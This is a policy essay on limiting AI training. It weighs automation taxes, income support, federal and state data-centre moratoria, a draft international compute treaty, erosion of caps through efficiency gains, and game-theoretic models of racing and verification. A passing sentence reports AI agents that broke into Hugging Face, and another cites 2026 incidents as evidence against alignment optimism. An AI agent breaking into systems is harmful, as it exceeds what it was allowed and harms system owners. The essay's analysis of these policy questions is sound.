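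The tax has two advantages over a training limit. It applies to models already on sale, and it discourages the least valuable automation first, because a firm will still automate any task where doing so saves more than the tax. A training limit blocks whatever the next model would have done, however valuable. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas did not test a training limit. In their model, it could stop AI from becoming cheaper or easier to fit into more tasks, but firms would have the same incentive to automate tasks the limit does not affect.

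Collecting the tax would be harder than calculating it. A tax office could use payroll and purchasing records to estimate how many tasks a firm has automated, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that even an imprecise tax would capture much of the gain. But a start-up that has never employed a bookkeeper hasn't replaced one with a machine, so it might pay nothing and undercut an older firm that pays the tax. Foreign competitors could do the same.

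If the government refunds the tax revenue to the industry in equal shares, the five firms end up better off than without the tax. If it gives the money to displaced workers, which seems fairer, the firms earn less than they would without the tax, even after the workers spend some of it on the firms' products. The firms would then have good reason to lobby against the tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest combining short-term payments with retraining, which would let the tax fall as more people found well-paid work.

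### Income support, and rules for employers

Anthropic (2026) sets out measures of this kind in its Economic Policy Framework, published in June, and ties them to the US unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
| --- | --- |
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all working-age adults, which could hold shares in AI companies; wage insurance; training grants; easier entry to licensed occupations; tax credits for firms that redeploy staff |
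| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance that starts automatically; help for the hardest-hit industries; monthly payments for people whose benefits have run out or who can't find a first job; rules and incentives to slow displacement |
| Above past peaks | Long-term income support. Possible methods include basic income and public investment funds, with taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use |

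Anthropic says it isn't ready to advocate specific policies for the last level, and it acknowledges that the evidence for policies at the other levels is mixed. Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. In the United States it seems to pay for itself by reducing spending on unemployment benefits and raising tax receipts, but the results from Canada and Germany are less encouraging. Traditional government retraining has had inconsistent results, while short courses tied to particular employers have raised incomes significantly. Tax credits for keeping staff can prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud.

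The unemployment rate is a poor trigger for responding to some of the harms that Korinek and colleagues describe. In their substantial scenario, workers' share of national income falls by about four percentage points, but unemployment stays so low that only Anthropic's mildest measures would apply. Even in the extreme scenario, unemployment only just passes the threshold for the middle level of measures. Anthropic recognises that people may keep their jobs while their pay gets worse, and wants governments to watch wages and the labour share too, but it doesn't say what level of either should prompt action.

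The proposal closest to a training limit is for unemployment of 10 per cent, at which point Anthropic would support rules and incentives to slow the rate at which firms displace workers. It wants these to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to the others. The framework doesn't specify the rules. A cap on dismissals wouldn't address much of the harm seen so far, because firms in the payroll data have hired fewer young people without shedding staff any faster. A cap could also reduce hiring further, because employers hesitate to hire people they can't dismiss.

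These rules would apply to Anthropic's customers, while Anthropic could continue training, which suits its commercial interest in selling models. But the customers decide whether to lay people off, so they are a sensible target for a policy about layoffs. In a summary of the framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic commits $350 million to research on such policies and to fellowships for people early in their careers.

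### The federal data-centre bill

Sanders's U.S. Senate bill to halt data-centre construction, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), relies more directly on the threat to jobs. It opens with predictions, including Elon Musk's claim that AI and robots "will replace all jobs" and Mustafa Suleyman's that AI will fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. The bill cites no labour statistics, and several of the people making these predictions sell AI, which gives them a reason to exaggerate what it can do.

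The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with densely packed or liquid-cooled equipment. It forbids both new construction and upgrades. It doesn't define an upgrade, but its definition of a data centre includes server racks, so companies might be unable to fill their existing buildings with newer chips. The bill would then limit training more tightly than a ban on new buildings alone.

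The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met the bill's economic conditions, such as preventing job displacement, required federal approval of AI products before release, and protected the environment. One of those laws would have to expressly end the moratorium. American companies could not export AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

The proposed moratorium is meant to slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up", according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026). The bill's export ban is meant to stop countries from racing to be the first to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors. The Senate bill went to the commerce committee. In *Ocasio-Cortez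 and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, Daly (2026) judged the legislation unlikely to advance in either chamber.

For workers, the moratorium would serve mainly as pressure on Congress. The laws required to end it might protect them, but the halt itself would leave existing data centres running. It has one advantage over a compute cap, because a shortage of chips restricts the use of AI as well as training. But companies could move chips from training to serving customers, and in Korinek and colleagues' model, wages make up a smaller share of the economy's income when computing power is scarce. Congress also could not be sure of preventing job displacement, so a moratorium that lasts until it does might never end.

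### State and local moratoria

States and towns have gone further than Congress, mostly for other reasons. In April Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, which the governor vetoed. New York's legislature approved a one-year pause in June, 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul instead signed a narrower executive order in July, making New York the first state with a moratorium in force. The legislature's bill had still not reached her in early December, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026).

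Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) reports that Hochul's order bars officials from reviewing incomplete permit applications for data centres of 50 megawatts or more while the state studies their effects. The order exempts data centres used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale Data Centers* reports that 39 applications were pending. But the New York–New Jersey market had only 657 megawatts in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 in Virginia. The head of a plumbers' and pipefitters' union objected that the pause "kills good-paying union jobs".

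A pause in Texas or Virginia would matter more. In August the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of data centres seeking a grid connection, and no project could move forward until it was finished. He also had regulators stop approving environmental permits. Regulators resumed approvals in November, after he lost re-election, according to *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (Foxhall, 2026). In Virginia a state senator, Russet Perry, has proposed a three-year moratorium from July 2027 (Krishnan, *Virginia Democratic Senator Proposes Statewide 3-Year Data Center Moratorium*, 2026).

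At least 76 cities, counties and towns had tried to pause or ban data centres by August, and most had succeeded, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). The true number is probably higher, since Sanders's office had counted more than 100 local moratoria in March. Most of these moratoria are pauses while officials write standards, according to Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026). Some haven't lasted. Hill County in Texas withdrew its moratorium after developers sued, according to FOX 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance*.

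Few of these measures are about jobs lost to AI. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, reviewed 473 state and federal bills and found that 47 had passed by the end of July, none of them federal. Opposition to AI itself often motivates local campaigners but is almost entirely absent from the state bills, which deal with electricity, water and land. Amodei sees the hostility to data centres as largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety. He has a reason to favour that view, because his company needs data centres, and people may just object to the noise and higher electricity bills. Either way, a local ban does little to protect jobs, because an employer in Albany can replace a bookkeeper with a model running in Virginia.

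### Remedies for the ethical harms

Rising electricity bills are the easiest of the ethical harms to address without limiting training. Regulators can make data centres pay for the power stations and lines they need, or supply their own power. Hochul is pursuing this in New York. The White House has a voluntary pledge to protect other customers, and Bernard reports that the pledge has made congressional Republicans more willing to support such rules. Amodei says AI companies should absorb the increases, and Anthropic has promised to do so. A binding rule would be better, since a company can abandon a promise when money is short.

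Licensing would do more for authors than a training limit, because a limit pays nobody for the books already used. Negotiating with millions of writers one at a time would be impractical, but radio stations solved a similar problem with songs in the 1920s by paying collecting societies for the right to play their whole catalogues. The societies divide the money among their members. A similar scheme for text might pay most writers very little, and it wouldn't satisfy writers who don't want their work used for training.

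The remedy for harm to people who label training data is to make AI companies answerable for conditions at their contractors. In 2023 Germany began requiring large companies to check their suppliers for abuses, and a similar duty could cover data workers' pay and conditions. Contractors might move the work to countries with weaker enforcement, so the duty has to apply to the company that buys the data.

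None of these measures would reduce the concentration of power in a few AI companies. Anthropic's investment accounts could give the public a share of the profits, but a small shareholder has no real say in what the next model does. These measures also wouldn't answer the objection that developers are risking people's lives without consent. If larger training runs increase that risk, a training limit addresses it more directly than any fee or tariff could.

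## Checking whether a limit would hold and what it could make worse

A training limit can reduce the risk of catastrophe only if it binds everyone able to train a dangerous model, and keeps binding them as chips and algorithms improve. Many critics doubt it would. Some also think it would do harm by putting a less careful country in the lead, causing a rush when it ended, or giving governments powers they would keep.

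### Whether a rival would overtake

China is the rival usually cited. Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind.

More recent estimates of the lag vary, but six months is a reasonable working figure. Epoch AI estimates that since January the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that the Chinese model took 93 days to match one American model but still trails the best closed models on another index. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned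 newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at about 3 per cent, though a small difference in scores can take months to close. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects the lag to grow to as much as nine months because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on training models on American models' outputs.

If the United States paused alone, China might need longer than six months to catch up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, points out that a follower advances partly by its own research and partly by copying the leader, and that it has less to copy as the gap closes. If the leader halts, the follower draws level after

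T = ln(1 + u)/δ

months, where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and u is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader stops. If copying supplies four-fifths of the follower's progress, a six-month lead lasts about a year. If the follower copies nothing, it lasts six months. Nobody has measured the share. Gan derives it from the AI Futures Project's judgement that catching up would take about 12 months.

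A longer pause would therefore need China to stop too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study when two competitors would hold back without anyone forcing them. Each chooses how fast to advance, while safety research moves at a fixed fraction s of full speed. Once the more advanced competitor gets ahead of safety, both face a hazard λ of a disaster that would end both their profits. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. There are three cases:

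- If λ is below (1 − s)(α − β), they race. The extra growth from racing is worth more than the danger, even when both do it.
- If λ is between (1 − s)(α − β) and (1 − s)α, they may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If λ is above (1 − s)α, pacing is stable and a permanent race is not. The danger is so great that the leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival won't.

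Suppose α is 60 per cent a year, β is 40 per cent, safety research moves at half of full speed and the hazard is constant. The two cutoffs are then 10 and 30 per cent a year. The median AI researcher's estimate of a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, spread over many years, is far below the first cutoff. The AI Futures Project's example of a 75 per cent chance within 18 months is far above the second. I invented the profit figures, but they show that rivals who disagree about the danger will also disagree about whether slowing down serves their interests.

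Applied to the United States and China, the model has two awkward implications. When the rivals pace, the leader waits while the follower catches up, and Amodei refuses to let an authoritarian state catch up. If each side sees the other's progress only after a delay, pacing in the middle range lasts only when the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh model companies and say only that their results might apply to countries. A government should care about its citizens' deaths as well as lost profits, which favours pacing, but it may also value a military lead.

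In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is in nobody's interest, because it would greatly raise the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and the winner might not gain a decisive advantage anyway. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that winning would bring such an advantage, but a government that thinks the danger is small could still rationally race.

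The US and Chinese governments have so far talked without agreeing to limit anything. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Associated Press, 2026) describes both countries as racing on in September while voicing concern. In October the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington would propose a joint warning system for AI incidents (Stan, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, 2026). *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. A warning system would be useful after an accident, but neither side could use it to find out how capable the other's unreleased models were.

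### A draft agreement

A verified limit might involve a coalition, led by the United States and China, that controls training runs, chips and research, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

| What the agreement covers | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Training runs above 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
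| Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training runs below 10²² | Unrestricted |
| More than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, in one place | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
| Research that makes general-purpose models more capable or helps people evade monitoring | Forbidden |

Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they need about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster of this size could therefore break the lower limit quite easily but would struggle to break the upper one.

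Governments would find existing chips through sales records, intelligence, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. They would track new ones from the few factories that make them. At first, inspectors would need physical access to the chips to check that companies were running existing models, not training new ones. They would also interview researchers, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions and, if those failed, action to disrupt their projects. The restrictions could end once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, among other conditions.

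Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, judge that governments could already track chip shipments and inspect data centres. Chips that securely report their own location or use don't yet exist even as working prototypes, and most of the halt plans they reviewed rely on some measure at that early stage. Inspectors can do some of the checking in person, but a country may refuse to let a rival's inspectors into a military data centre.

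### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

Even perfect inspection would not stop researchers from getting more out of each operation. If training efficiency grows g-fold a year, a cap of C operations allows as much effective training after t years as

C × gᵗ

operations would have bought at the start. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reports estimates of g from 3 to 60.

| Yearly gain (g) | Effective cap after one year | After two years | After three years | Time until it has grown 100-fold |
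| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 × C | 9 × C | 27 × C | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 10 × C | 100 × C | 1,000 × C | 2 years |
| 60 | 60 × C | 3,600 × C | 216,000 × C | 1.1 years |

The last column shows how long developers under the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ operations would take to match what a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, could achieve at the starting level of efficiency. The highest estimates measure how little compute developers need to match a capability that someone else has already reached, so they probably exaggerate how fast anyone could pass today's frontier under a cap. A cap would also stop researchers from testing ideas in large runs. But g could rise if AI takes over more of the research.

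Erosion of the cap matters little during a short pause. If training efficiency triples each year, the effective cap rises by about 73 per cent in six months. A lasting cap would have to fall every year to offset these gains, and so would the number of chips people could own without monitoring. A limit of 16 chips would drop to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years and less than one after three.

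The draft treaty restricts research to avoid this and to guard against sudden jumps in efficiency. The transformer design alone cut the computing power needed for training about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Barnett thinks any government wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would need some research restrictions. These would be much harder to enforce than a cap on computing power, since developing an idea requires no special building and very little electricity.

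### Chips that pile up during a pause

If companies keep buying chips while training is paused, they can move faster when the pause ends. In Gan's 18-month scenario, which ends with AI that beats top experts, computing power keeps doubling every six months during a pause, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research.

Applying those assumptions to a pause at the start gives these results:

| Length of pause | Time to the final system after restarting | Net delay |
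| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18 months | – |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |

A year's pause therefore delays the final system by only about five months. It still gives safety researchers more time overall, but leaves regulators less time to react during the most dangerous stages.

A limit on the speed of progress after the restart would prevent the jump. So would a halt to chip production, which Barnett and colleagues consider because advanced chip factories are few, expensive and easy for rivals to watch. But halting production would also restrict ordinary uses of AI, so it would cost far more than a pause in training. The model may overestimate the build-up of chips, since companies forbidden to train would probably order fewer. However, Barnett warns that governments expecting a limit might stockpile chips beforehand and keep them outside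 the monitored system.

### Surveillance

At a panel in New York in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that Hendrycks would exempt narrow models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and let companies keep selling access to existing models. He said that he used to favour narrower technical rules, but that companies had blocked them for years. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing the pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

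The amount of surveillance needed depends on the smallest run that inspectors have to catch. At the chip speed used above, a three-month run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 32,000 chips and 44 megawatts of power. A government can find a site like that from electricity and sales records, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Sixteen chips, by contrast, fit in a single cabinet. Hodak's objection is therefore weak against a one-year pause on the largest runs but strong against a ban that has to last for decades while algorithms improve. The draft treaty says that monitoring people's home computers would be morally undesirable and might not be possible.

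The paper accepts that governments could abuse powers to track chips and researchers, but argues that the present course is worse because whoever controlled an aligned superintelligence, perhaps only one to ten people, could have unrivalled power. This is a serious argument for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it is less reassuring to people who think the danger is remote or who doubt that governments would give up emergency powers once it had passed. Narrow legal powers, joint control by several countries and public reporting would reduce the risk of abuse.

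### Who would gain

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that leading companies would use regulation to protect themselves. Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics with the same worry.

The worry that a limit would favor the largest companies is reasonable. An audit costing $50 million a year is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but could ruin a start-up. A pause could also be profitable for the leading companies, which could keep selling their best models without paying to develop better ones. Competition authorities would normally object if the companies agreed to a pause among themselves, but a government order would make it legal.

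But a compute threshold exempts start-ups that can't afford large runs, and a pause lets smaller competitors catch up with the leaders. Sacks's charge is also harder to make against Hendrycks's pause, because Amodei opposes pausing. Bender and Hanna make a different charge, that warnings about all-powerful AI are hype that makes the product sound more impressive. Neither charge shows whether the danger is real. Both are good reasons for people outside the industry to write the rules, and for those rules to let newcomers develop models up to the same limit as everyone else.

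### Whether an early pause would spoil a later one

A pause that produced nothing useful could make the next one harder to justify, because people might take later warnings less seriously. So far only a call for a pause has failed, not a pause itself, and that did no obvious damage. Three years after companies ignored the 2023 letter calling for a pause, *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) describes talk of existential risk as having gone mainstream, though Trump was resisting a slowdown.

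Limits on nuclear testing are a partial precedent for limits on AI training. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped their tests in late 1958 without agreeing on inspections. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and soon exploded the largest bomb ever tested. The pause failed in much the way critics of an AI pause predict, but in 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground.

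The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would limit alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4 and make a sudden leap in capabilities more likely. She also argued that it would push research underground or into countries with looser rules.

Her point about alignment research, which Amodei now makes too, has held up best, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face relied on abilities that GPT-4 didn't have. But the argument can't justify continuing forever, because a stronger model will always be more informative than the current one, and at some point it will also be too dangerous to build.

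The other two predictions are harder to judge because nobody paused. Progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, and Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier, so avoiding a pause did not prevent either problem. A pause by the United States alone could still have made both worse. Belrose was also optimistic about alignment, and the incidents of 2026 are evidence against that optimism.

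### How long governments can wait

Governments that wait may gradually lose the ability to impose a limit. Barnett lists 15 ways this could happen, from smuggled chips to public dependence on AI. He rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse. The last five are better algorithms, new methods that need less computing power, the creation of a dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of one that acts autonomously.

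A dangerous model is hard to eliminate once it has been trained. Training might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run the finished model. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so no country could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. After such a model was trained, inspectors would have to watch small clusters as well as large ones.

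Gan finds that an agreement already in force can also run out of time. In his example, each country values a mutual pause at 2.5, a race at 1.0 and a secret advance that its rival fails to answer at 3.2. A country caught in time ends up in the race. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught is about 32 per cent:

0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

Inspectors must find a violation before the cheat catches up with the leader. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, but computing power keeps growing, so it takes only 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. Finding violations faster costs more. On Gan's figures, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19.

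The agreement could last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but would never be worthwhile if it cost twice as much. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, so on the same figures the agreement would fail from the start. China's progress in making its own chips may therefore matter more to a future agreement than its present lag.

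Gan made up the values for illustration, and a 32 per cent chance of detection would reassure few generals, because 68 per cent of attempts would go undetected. The example also treats a temporary lead as decisive, even though in Gan's scenario a country that cheated at the start would overtake the paused leader but still lose the race to the final system. The direction of the result is more reliable than the date. A secret advance takes less time as chips accumulate, and a limit on new chips would slow that trend.

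Barnett wants governments to preserve the option of a halt, which is unsurprising because he works for the institute that drafted the treaty. But the first steps don't require anyone to stop training. Governments can register large clusters, track chip sales and test inspection methods with a rival while they are still deciding whether to pause. The records will be an unnecessary expense if governments never pause, but those that wait until they are certain may lose track of the chips.
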